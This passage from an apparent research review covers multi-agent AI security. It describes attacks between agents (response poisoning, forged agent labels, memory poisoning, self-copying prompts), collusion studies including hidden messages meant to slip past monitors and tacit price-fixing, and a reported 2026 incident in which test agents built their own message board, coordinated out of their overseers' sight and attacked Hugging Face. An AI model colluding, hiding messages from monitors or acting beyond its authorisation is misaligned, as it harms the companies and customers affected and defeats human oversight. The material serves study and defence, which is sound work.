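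In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tried to measure such steps separately. Their system had six agents that analysed company filings, including one that checked regulatory compliance. They tested 14 kinds of attack, with 50 versions of each, and counted an attempt as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope. Seven of the 14 kinds used messages between agents or the orchestrator's coordination.

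| Attack | What goes wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Response poisoning | An agent's answer carries instructions for the agent that receives it | 36% |
| Format mimicry | An agent's answer imitates a system message | 34% |
| Routing manipulation | The orchestrator sends work to an unsuitable agent | 32% |
| Context pollution | Very long answers push the receiver's own instructions out of its input | 28% |
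| Result poisoning | One bad answer corrupts the combined result | 28% |
| Delegation-chain manipulation | An agent requests work from agents outside the intended path | 26% |
| Suppressed termination | The orchestrator fails to end a compromised job | 24% |

The figures are upper estimates because Paul and Nandy reported each attack's highest rate across GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and rewrote attack texts that failed in early rounds. With fifty attempts, a measured rate of 26% is also compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 40%, so the order of the rows means little.

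They call the orchestrator the most vulnerable agent because it was a target in 8 of the 14 attacks, but that count only reflects which attacks they chose to design. The orchestrator was harder to fool: the eight attacks aimed at it alone worked 16% to 32% of the time, compared with 48% for poisoned documents given to the retrieval agent and 44% for poisoned responses from outside services to the code agent. An attacker would probably do better to start with an agent that reads outside material, as the sender of the invoice did, and rely on that agent's output to carry the attack further. The damage from a misled orchestrator may still be greater. In Paul and Nandy's example of bad routing, compliance-sensitive work goes to the code agent, which has no compliance rules to apply.

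Someone with access to the infrastructure can achieve this without fooling any model. Yang and colleagues describe studies in which attackers intercept or rewrite messages between agents without altering the agents. Changing where messages go can be enough. At the wholesaler, an intruder who controlled the message router could send the coder's totals straight to the emailer, so that the reader never compared them with the original invoices. The company would lose this check even though every message was genuine and unaltered. Most experiments fix the routes and roles before they start, so there is less evidence about systems that reroute work while they run.

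### Agents under a false label

The wholesaler's orchestrator always works with the same three agents. Larger systems choose agents from a register, and an orchestrator has little information about an agent it hasn't worked with before except the register's description, such as an Agent2Agent card. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which forged cards changed which agent was chosen. The paper's own benchmark, TrustFork, tests how much power a label gives an agent once it has joined the team.

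In each of TrustFork's 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator could consult four other agents. One had a risky private goal, such as following the instructions in a malicious web page, and the other three served the user. Each agent could have a label giving its model, its tier (frontier or efficient) or whether it shared the orchestrator's model family. The label could be true, false or absent. Mao and colleagues ran the tasks on 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the agents and identifies them to the orchestrator. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, so these results are much more current than those on GPT-4o.

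Swapping the family labels made the orchestrator obtain the risky agent's answer nearly three times as often. In one run, a user wanted to free disk space, and the installed cleaning tool would have deleted every cache directory. The orchestrator assigned the tool to an outside agent that was labeled as part of the orchestrator's own family, while the agent that really belonged to the family only inspected the tool. Another agent checked the work after the deletion, and the task ended as a success.

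Consulting more agents was of limited help. When the orchestrator had to consult all four, a safer answer was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%. When another agent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still adopted the risky agent's advice or let that agent act 72% of the time, averaged over the 16 systems.

That last figure sounds worse than it is, since Mao and colleagues found that systems kept trusting a contradicted agent in only 760 of 27,826 valid runs, or under 3%. The number is low because in most runs the conflict never arose in that form. Taking bad advice also did not always lead to damage. When the conflict did arise, Kimi K3, in the OpenCode harness, sided with the contradicted agent in 92% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 49%, yet Kimi K3 had the lowest score for final harm of all 16 systems. Another language model assigned these scores, and it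 agreed well but not perfectly with human experts on a sample of 96 runs.

TrustFork shows that a label can influence which agents do the work and which check it before the orchestrator has seen any evidence about them. It gives the attacker a place on the team from the start, so it doesn't test how hard it is to get a false entry into a real company's register.

### Poisoned shared state

Entries in the common file outlast the job that produced them, so a false one can affect work unrelated to the original document. Suppose a doctored invoice leads the wholesaler's reader to save a note that a supplier's new bank details have been confirmed. Even if the company deleted the invoice the next day, another agent preparing a payment a month later would still find the note, and it would look like something the company had confirmed itself.

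Planting such entries can be easy. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes MINJA, an attack on an agent's long-term memory that needs no access to the memory. The attacker only sends queries, as any user might, and the agent stores the harmful records itself. The attack got records into memory 98.2% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often a stored record makes a later task go wrong. Another study that Chu reviews found that planted entries can redirect an agent's control flow across tasks, much as a false status report would, but with a delay.

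Delayed effects are difficult to study. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey, which covers 116 papers up to April 2026, tests attacks that build up over several sessions. TrustFork, which appeared in September 2026, begins to fill this gap by including poisoned memories and workflows that span more than one session.

Cleaning up takes more than deleting the false entry. Agents write summaries of summaries and plans based on earlier plans, and each may be influenced by the false entry without repeating it. Yang and colleagues therefore treat it as a basic design question whether a company can trace and revoke both an entry and what its agents derived from it.

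### Spread from agent to agent

If a planted text also makes an agent pass it on, one compromised agent can be enough for the text to reach all the others. The classic demonstration, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), used an image instead of text. It simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs, all running on LLaVA-1.5, a model that processes both images and text. Each agent kept an album of recent images. In every round, half the agents picked an image from their album and asked their partner about it, and the partner saved the image. One image, placed in a single agent's album, was designed so that an agent would pick it whatever the agent planned to talk about, and would produce harmful text when it did. After 27 to 31 rounds, almost all of the million agents were infected.

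The spread follows the same mathematics as an epidemic. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier infects the agent it questions, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. Only half the agents ask questions in any round, and a new infection requires a carrier to question an agent that is still clean, so

change in c per round = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

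While carriers are rare, 1 − c is close to 1, so the share of carriers changes by about β/2 − γ of itself each round. If β is more than twice γ, the share grows until it settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, three-quarters of the agents would end up as carriers. If β is at most twice γ, the infection dies out, however many agents carried the image at the start. Defenders can therefore aim for that ratio, although Gu and colleagues had no practical method of reaching it.

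Having more agents offers little protection, because the number of rounds an infection needs to spread grows with the logarithm of the number of agents. If every contact passed on the infection and no agent recovered, spreading through a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than spreading through a million.

The simulation's million identical agents, which chat at random, do not resemble a company's system, and one image could work on all of them partly because they shared a model. The more useful lesson is that recovery depended on how long agents kept images. New images pushed old ones out of a limited album, so a longer album meant slower recovery. If agents share a file that nobody ever clears, the recovery rate is zero, and in this model any chance of infection is then enough for the infection to reach every agent eventually.

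In the same year, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* showed that plain text could also copy itself from agent to agent. According to Triedman and colleagues, this text got systems running on GPT-4o to take harmful actions, such as leaking data or creating scams, more than 80% of the time.

Later studies examine infections that spread through more than messages. Yang and colleagues cite AgentWorm, which spreads through communication, stored state and agents' actions, and *When Child Inherits*, which covers agents that create other agents. A new agent may inherit the compromise along with its creator's memory and permissions, so shutting down the original agent would not end the attack. Researchers have studied how infections spread far more than how to recover from them.

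### Blocking that spreads

An attacker may just want the system to stop working. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines self-copying text with an instruction that traps an agent in a loop. The affected agent repeats the same useless response and passes the instruction to its neighbours. It also passes the instruction back to itself, so it doesn't recover. The text contains nothing obviously harmful, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests is unlikely to refuse it.

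The researchers started each attack at a random agent and measured what share of the agents it blocked. They compared the results with those of an older injection that tells an agent to repeat its last action and get others to do the same. The ranges below cover GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

| Topology | Agents blocked by CORBA | Turns until the peak | Agents blocked by the older attack |
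|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 92–98% | 3.7–4.4 | 72–82% |
| Ring | 85–98% | 4.4–5.5 | 47–57% |
| Chain | 78–88% | 5.5–6.7 | 43–45% |
| Tree | 57–92% | 4.9–7.6 | 37–52% |
| Random | 67–75% | 5.8–6.3 | 32–57% |

The star layout, which the wholesaler uses, did worst. Every agent is at most two steps from every other, and all traffic goes through the orchestrator at the centre, so a block there affects the whole team. The centre would also be the natural place for a filter, but these systems had none there.

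CORBA had less of an advantage when agents shared their chat history and could address the whole group at once, and the older attack sometimes did better. In a group of five GPT-3.5-turbo agents on AutoGen, the older attack blocked 74% of the agents and CORBA blocked 22%. CORBA's ability to copy itself from neighbour to neighbour presumably matters less when one message can reach everybody.

Zhou and colleagues present the attack as a way to both stop the agents and drain computing resources, but their two main measures are how many agents stopped and how quickly, not how much computing the loops used. Yang and colleagues found little other direct evidence on such attacks, so it is unclear how far one compromised agent could exhaust a budget or a service that others depend on. Paul and Nandy's suppressed termination is a related danger, because a job that never ends also keeps using resources.

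### Incidents, and attackers who bring their own orchestrator

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments, and few of them test complex teams of agents. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and looks closely at 22 that tested attacks and published their code, data or attack texts. Most of the 22 attacked single agents. Baek and colleagues warn that this describes their selection and does not prove that other work is missing.

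The real products these papers mention also tend to be single agents. Naik and colleagues write that an outside researcher hijacked Anthropic's computer-use agent within days of its release in 2024 and got it to run harmful commands. Chu mentions ShadowPrompt, a weakness in a browser extension for Claude. Chu's survey opens with three "production incidents", including one in which a compromised agent takes over a company's whole orchestration network. But it describes all three as things that can happen, and gives no companies or dates.

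A better-known case involves the other form of orchestration abuse, in which the attacker owns the agents. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign it called GTG-1002. The attackers ran AI agents under their own orchestration and divided the work into parts that each looked innocent in isolation. Chu calls it the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign, but that can only mean the first disclosed, since spies who run their own agents have no reason to reveal their campaigns.

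An attacker can exploit the same weakness as the doctored invoice by dividing a harmful job among their own agents. Each agent sees a harmless task and cannot see what the finished parts are for. Naik and colleagues cite a model misuse study by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt which suggests that this works. In the study, an adversary split a harmful task into pieces, gave them to models that were each safe when judged alone, and combined the answers into something harmful. The adversary could also choose a suitable model for each piece, whereas someone who attacks a company's agents has to use the models the company picked.

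The wholesaler can change its agents' permissions, but the victim of an attacker's own agents sees only an intrusion into its computers. The attacker's orchestrator holds the full plan, though the company that supplies the model may be able to reconstruct it from many separate requests if it can tell that they belong to the same operation.

Chu cites the espionage campaign and ShadowPrompt as confirmation that attackers are exploiting weaknesses in agents' tools and the ecosystem around them. ShadowPrompt fits that description, but the campaign fits it less well because the attackers were using agents they had set up themselves. The campaign is not evidence that anyone has taken over another organisation's orchestrator.

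## How do AI agents collude?

Agents can collude explicitly, by exchanging plans, or tacitly, by settling on the same harmful strategy without communicating. In explicit collusion at the wholesale company, the coder might tell the reader which totals are wrong, and the reader might agree to approve them anyway. The pricing agents of two rival wholesalers could collude tacitly if each finds that its price cuts lead the other to cut too, and both stop cutting.

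Agents can get a joint aim from an instruction, from training, or from a reward that happens to be higher when they collude. Agents that start without a joint aim may also gradually influence each other into breaking rules together. Explicit collusion requires a communication channel as well as an aim, and researchers often supply one or both. If they tell the agents to collude, the experiment can show what the agents are able to do. If they only open a private channel, the results are better evidence of what the agents tend to do, though a company's system may have no such channel.

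### Five reviewers who miss the same flaw

Agents that check each other's work protect a company less when they fail together. Suppose five agents review every payment, and each misses 10% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all five miss a given flaw is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they always miss the same flaws, the probability is 1 in 10, the same as with a single reviewer.

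Most groups probably fall somewhere in between. Let s be the share of cases in which the five behave like a single reviewer, and suppose they are independent in the rest. Then

chance that all five miss = 0.1 × s + 0.1⁵ × (1 − s)

| Share of cases in which the five behave like one (s) | All five miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| 0% | Once in 100,000 |
| 1% | About once in 1,000 |
| 10% | About once in 100 |
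| 100% | Once in 10 |

With only 1% dependence, all five reviewers miss the flaw together about 100 times as often as five independent reviewers would. Adding more reviewers barely helps, because the first term does not depend on the number of reviewers.

Agents can be dependent in this way without colluding, most obviously when they run on the same model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), then had several models review the work. When one model reviewed it twice in separate sessions, both reviews caught 52% of the errors that either one found. When two different models reviewed it, the overlap was 37% to 46%. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material together caught 43% of all the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model together caught 57%.

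That gain may come from the second reviewer's ability rather than from its being a different model, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone. Song also had to discard one batch of same-model reviews of uncertain origin and could not verify the rest, so the comparison needs repeating.

Using a different model as the reviewer also removes only part of the dependence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models even when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models, so better reviewers may share more of their remaining mistakes. On one leaderboard, according to Song, pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models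 choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger dependence in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But this measure exaggerates the dependence, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

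*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) documents three cases in software review where several agents all agreed on a wrong finding, and concludes that unanimity alone should not raise confidence. Five identical reviewers who agree provide only as much evidence as one, so a company that counts them as five separate reviews will be far too confident.

Collusion makes the problem harder to measure. The wholesaler can estimate a shared blind spot by planting known errors and counting how often the reader and the coder both miss them. If the two agents colluded, they could catch every planted error they recognised as a test and still approve the errors they had agreed to ignore. The measured failure rate would then understate how often both agents let real errors through.

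### A private channel between teammates

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, February 2026, since revised) is the most detailed test of explicit collusion within a team that is supposed to cooperate. The researchers gave teams of agents a joint task with a known score, opened a private channel between two of the agents, and measured whether those two gained at the others' expense.

In one task, each agent represents a software engineer and can claim one work ticket. The agents have private information about their skills and free hours. The team scores points for completed tickets, more for urgent ones, and loses points when a ticket goes to someone unsuited to it or two agents claim the same one. The agents discuss their plans over several rounds and then choose their tickets. In a second task, hospital departments schedule patients while another agent, the provisioner, distributes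 scarce supplies. In a third, agents schedule meetings.

These are distributed constraint optimisation problems, which means that each agent controls some of the choices and the team tries to maximise one total. Because the rules of scoring are explicit, the researchers can calculate what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. An agent's regret is the number of points it lost by not making its own best choice, given what everyone else did. If it took a ticket worth 4 points to it when it could have had one worth 7, its regret is 3. The main measure compares the two agents on the private channel, the coalition, with the rest:

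coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

For a second measure, GPT-5.4 scored the messages for evidence of collusion, from 0 (none) to 5 (collusion clearly existed and was central to the discussion). On 36 transcripts, its scores agreed with those of human readers about as well as one human reader agreed with the others.

In the "unprompted" condition, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel but no motive to collude. They gave the pair the same instructions as the other agents and presented the private channel just like the public one. In the "prompted" condition, they also gave the pair a motive by telling them to maximise their joint reward. The researchers tested 19 models and compared both conditions with teams that had only a public channel.

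| Compared with teams that had no private channel | Channel only | Channel and motive |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The statistical tests by Nakamura and colleagues support a weaker claim than their abstract, which says that most models show a propensity to collude when given the private channel. Across the 19 models, the channel raised the collusion score by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised coalition advantage by an average of 0.31, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero or negative. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, and about half would show a small rise by chance even if the channel had no effect on what the agents did.

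Even collusive talk rose by only half a point, on a scale where a full point separates no evidence from "very weak hints". In the paper's example of an unprompted message, one agent claims a ticket, suggests that its partner take another, and proposes that they avoid duplicates, as a good teammate would. The two agents also had more opportunity to communicate than the others, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of an extra channel.

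The best evidence that a channel alone can change what agents do comes from 50 paired runs with GPT-4.1-mini, in which its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). But the researchers describe this finding as exploratory. They chose the model for the longer test because it had already shown a large effect, which makes a positive result more likely.

Agents that talked about colluding also did not reliably do so when the researchers gave them a motive. Some planned to collude and then chose actions that did not help the coalition, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Models with higher collusion scores did not gain more from colluding; the correlation was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Letting Kimi K2 colluders choose first made little difference, so they were not failing just because other agents had taken the best tickets. Prompts that encouraged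 deception and manipulation gave Kimi K2's coalition less of an advantage than a plain instruction to maximise its joint reward.

An agent's position on the team mattered more than aggressive instructions. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the provisioner usually gained an advantage because the provisioner controlled supplies everyone needed. Coalitions of departments often failed because they could do less. When a coalition with the provisioner pursued its own reward, the team's overall result stayed about as good as without collusion, so a hospital that monitored only that result would not have noticed the collusion. The overall result fell clearly when the researchers told such a coalition to damage the team even at its own expense.

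At the wholesale company, a private link between the reader and the coder would therefore be a reason for caution, but not proof that they will use it against the company. Colosseum's tasks are also short, and they leave out the memory and long working relationships through which two agents might learn that covering for each other benefits them both.

### Fraudsters with a common instruction

Agents that have been told to work together against others can gain much more from a private channel. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of language models, with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters. The fraudsters started with posts based on 28 common kinds of scam, such as fake investments and charities. They could post, comment and send private messages, and a fraud succeeded when a user agreed to transfer money.

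The researchers instructed each fraudster to get as many users as possible to transfer money, and let the fraudsters recognise each other's posts and exchange private messages. The fraudsters decided for themselves whether and how to cooperate. Because they already had a common goal, only their division of labour was spontaneous, although Ren and colleagues describe the collaboration itself as spontaneous.

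To measure the effect of collusion, the researchers ran the simulation with and without letting the fraudsters share information and coordinate in private. The fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-R1 and the users on Qwen-2.5-32B.

| | Users defrauded | Private conversations that ended in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Without private coordination | 17.0% | 35.0% |
| With private coordination | 41.0% | 60.2% |

The paper does not report how much this comparison would vary if repeated. Elsewhere, it reports rates of 11%, 12% and 15% for the same combination of DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters and Qwen users. The gap of 24 percentage points is much larger than the 4-point spread among those rates.

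The fraudsters' behaviour suggests how coordination helped. With DeepSeek-R1, about 15% of fraudulent posts had a comment from another fraudster, which made them more visible, and at least two fraudsters privately contacted the same user in 41% of cases. With DeepSeek-V3, the figures were about 9% and 6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 64% of private conversations, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1, but defrauded only 17% of users. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepSeek-R1's public activity and use of accomplices.

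Many models were poor at organised fraud. They repeated steps, drifted from the task or failed to notice when to stop. But they rarely refused: Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 0.3% of the time. The exception was Llama 3.1 405B, which often chose to do nothing. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence of how current ones would respond to the same instructions.

The 41% figure depends heavily on the victims. DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters deceived 11% of users running on Qwen-2.5-32B, 4% of those running on the larger Qwen-2.5-72B, and 1% of those running on DeepSeek-V3 itself. With 50 ordinary users for every fraudster instead of 10, the share of victims fell to 1.4%. These rates therefore don't predict how many people would fall for such a scheme. The comparison between runs with and without coordination is more informative, because both had the same kind of victims.

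This collusion is also a swarm attack on outsiders. It shows that private coordination can multiply the harm done by agents with a bad goal, but it is weak evidence of whether a company's own agents would turn against the company.

### Messages hidden in ordinary text

A company can remove a private channel or read the messages in it, but agents might still hide messages in the channel that everyone can see. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of why agents might do this, when a monitor could detect it, and how well the models of the time could do it.

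One argument is that agents can have a motive to collude without any wish to deceive. Suppose an agent is rewarded both for achieving its goal and for keeping the rules, and a monitor can penalise only the violations it detects. The agent receives 10 for working honestly and 14 for colluding, but loses 6 if the monitor catches it.

| Behaviour | Goal | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 10 | 0 | 10 |
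| Open collusion | 14 | −6 | 8 |
| Secret collusion | 14 | 0 | 14 |

Training that favours higher rewards would then favour secret collusion. Motwani and colleagues say that their assumptions also make open collusion the worst option, but this is true only if the penalty exceeds the gain. With a penalty of 3, open collusion would earn 11, still more than honest work. They also assume that the monitor never discovers the secret. In this example, a penalty of 6 would deter secret collusion if the monitor caught it more than two-thirds of the time, because the expected loss would then exceed the gain of 4.

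How often a monitor can catch it depends on how closely messages with hidden content resemble ordinary ones. In the information-theoretic definition, a hidden message is undetectable when its distribution matches that of ordinary text. This means that every possible text is exactly as likely to appear with a hidden message as without one. Let P(x) be the probability of the text x in ordinary communication and Q(x) its probability when messages carry hidden content. For any test a monitor could apply to the text,

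share of hidden messages flagged − share of ordinary messages flagged ≤ ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum covers all possible texts. If the two distributions are identical, the right-hand side is zero. A test that flags 30% of the hidden messages must then also flag 30% of the ordinary ones, so it does no better than picking messages at random. A more intelligent monitor would not help, because the text contains no evidence to find.

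The guarantee covers only the text, so a monitor might still learn something from the agents' internal states or from what they do after a message arrives. The agents also need to share knowledge that the monitor lacks. In practice, nobody knows the exact distribution of ordinary messages between a reader and a coder, so it is hard for agents to match that distribution and for a monitor to notice small departures from it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) notes that current detection relies on informal signs, such as whether a text looks suspicious to another model.

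The models of 2024 were far from meeting this standard. Motwani and colleagues tested six, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on the separate skills that hidden communication requires, and on whether a sender and a receiver could get a message past an overseer. The researchers assigned these tasks, so the results measure ability, not inclination. Two copies of GPT-4 independently settled on the same simple scheme 56% of the time, but on the same complex one only 16%. Two GPT-4 agents coordinated without the overseer noticing in about 26% of attempts. The researchers concluded that models lacked the ability to use advanced methods and that monitoring with ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk, but they warned that GPT-4 was a large improvement on earlier models.

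One of their case studies did test whether a model was inclined to pass on information secretly. The researchers gave GPT-4 confidential information about companies, told it several times not to share any, and had a user ask for investment advice. GPT-4 refused until the researchers provided background knowledge that let it answer in a way the overseer supposedly could not understand, and then it gave the information away. They gave it no reason to do so beyond the user's request. The case involves one agent and a person, and the researchers present it as a qualitative example, so it doesn't show that two agents would do the same.

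In later tests, models still differed greatly in their ability to recover hidden messages. For *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) collected 7,200 texts from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all smaller models in their companies' ranges. The researchers told the models to hide messages and supplied both the messages and the rule for hiding them. When all three models were given the same 158 texts, Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT 19 and Claude one. A company therefore can't assume that its agents are unable to read a hidden message just because another model of similar size failed.

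The usual test checks whether the receiver recovers the hidden message, and it can be wrong in both directions. Tailor and colleagues found 168 texts that contained a message the receiver missed, and about 700 in which the sender had hidden the message in a form not specified in the instructions. When they changed one character of a hidden message, Gemini still returned the original in 44 of 58 cases, possibly because it filled in a likely word instead of reading the text exactly. The study did not test whether a monitor would have noticed the messages, or whether any model would hide one without being told to.

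Training can also produce such behaviour. Nakamura and colleagues note earlier work in which researchers trained pairs of senders and receivers to communicate covertly. But here again, the researchers were trying to produce the behaviour. None of these experiments shows a company's agents inventing a hidden channel during ordinary work and using it against the company.

### High prices without a message

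Tacit collusion does not require a communication channel. Economists explain it through reward and punishment in repeated competition, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes. Suppose two wholesalers sell identical goods and could together earn 100 a week at the highest price customers would pay. If both charge that price, each earns 50. If one charges slightly less, it takes all the customers and earns almost 100 that week, but the other then starts a price war and neither earns anything afterwards.

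Let δ be the value that a seller puts on a pound next week compared with a pound today. Keeping the price high is worth 50 + 50δ + 50δ² + …, which adds up to 50/(1 − δ). The seller has no reason to undercut if

50/(1 − δ) ≥ 100, that is, δ ≥ ½

Patient sellers can therefore keep prices high without agreeing to do so. With three sellers, each earns a third of the total and the threshold rises to two-thirds. Collusion thus becomes harder to sustain as the number of sellers grows.

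Language model agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level in a study by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, summarised in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). The agents had no way to communicate and were told nothing about coordination. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how high prices went. The agents' written plans often mentioned a fear of price wars, which fits the theory, but *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* points out that a correlation between what agents write and what they charge does not prove that the reasoning caused the price.

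*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examined what makes such collusion break down. Pairs of similar, patient agents kept prices above the competitive level, again without being told to collude, and a check with GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern. Prices fell towards that level when the agents differed in certain ways. In theory, a difference in patience should have this effect because the less patient seller has more reason to undercut the other.

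A difference in model size did not reduce collusion, and sometimes strengthened it. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Regulators may therefore be unable to rely on competition between a large firm's powerful model and a small firm's cheap one to keep prices down.

Rewards can make tacit collusion more stable. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) studied an automatic procedure that improved market agents' prompts over time. These agents coordinated better and kept prices steadier than agents that learned only from the history they were shown, and their strategies also worked in unfamiliar markets. They were given no explicit means of coordination. A company that repeatedly tunes its pricing agent for profit could similarly cause collusion without intending to.

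A high price is weaker evidence of collusion than a message that proposes a high price. An agent may charge too much because it has not explored lower prices, and two agents with the same model may make the same mistake. To establish tacit collusion, researchers need to show that the agents respond to each other, for example that one cuts its price after the other does and raises it again when the other returns to the high price. These markets were also all simulations with few sellers and simple rules.

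Agents' stated reasoning does not reliably show whether they are colluding either. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers. They measured separately whether a model's explanation matched the structure of its decisions and whether it reported its intentions accurately. The most collusive model was open about its intention to cooperate but misdescribed how it reached its prices. The model whose explanations best matched its decisions also kept prices above the competitive level in both two-seller and three-seller markets. An agent can therefore overcharge customers while explaining itself honestly and sending its rivals no messages.

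Telling agents not to collude may help in some settings. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a simple instruction to avoid collusion changed prices. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes another study in which banning collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, while a mechanism that enforced the ban did.

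## How do groups of agents lead one another to break rules?

In most of the collusion experiments, researchers gave the agents a private channel, a common aim, or both. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing set up their own channel, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to cooperate. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

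Three outside researchers also investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two work for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had a copy of the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught several errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

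### Impossible tasks and a message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program using one specified flaw. To pass, an agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block such work and ran the agents in closed environments. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

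Some of the tasks (30% to 40%, according to the test's creators) had no solution, because the specified flaw could not lead to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, or 22%, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, so nearly all the agents that turned to each other were stuck. If each task counts once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

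On 8 July, one agent noticed that others were using the same internal store of software packages, and that it could leave text there for them to see. It posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

These 1,200 agents were only a few per cent of those OpenAI had launched, and they were not typical. Most had failed at their task and looked for a way to cheat before they found the board. According to OpenAI, agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part. The behaviour of these 1,200 is therefore weak evidence of what an average agent would do if it found such a board.

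Agents had used the store as a message board before. In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking others to upload it, and other agents found the note and copied the idea. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents exchanging messages through the store, and decided that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the store. It replaced the store, which erased the old messages, but the managers in charge of incident response did not realize how significant the board was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the new board appeared the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

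Deleting the messages did not help for long, because the tendency to leave them came partly from the model itself. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The model had learned to collaborate through an official tool, and OpenAI believes it generalised from that tool to improvised channels. In one of the training runs behind the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing on data, rose sharply. Some of those agents scored better as a result, so the training rewarded them for it.

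### From a shared mistake to an attack

Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would review their transcripts and disqualify any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI ran no such check.

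Almost everything the group did afterwards depended on this false belief. Earlier agents passed it on to later arrivals as an established fact, sometimes warning them not to look at their own flag in case it spoiled their record. An isolated agent could have made the same mistake, since each agent could read the paper, but it would not have had hundreds of others working on the same imaginary obstacle.

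About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget introduced itself, took over the founder's notes and began coordinating the work. It sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator, often through another agent that had delegated part of its own assignment. The agents built this orchestration layer without any person designing it, and they developed rules that let an agent claim a job, ask the others to hold off, or veto a step. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some of them began to sign their messages cryptographically.

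These rules did not always restrain the agents. One agent announced a risky step, said it would go ahead unless somebody objected, and waited about 40 seconds. It took the lack of objections as consent.

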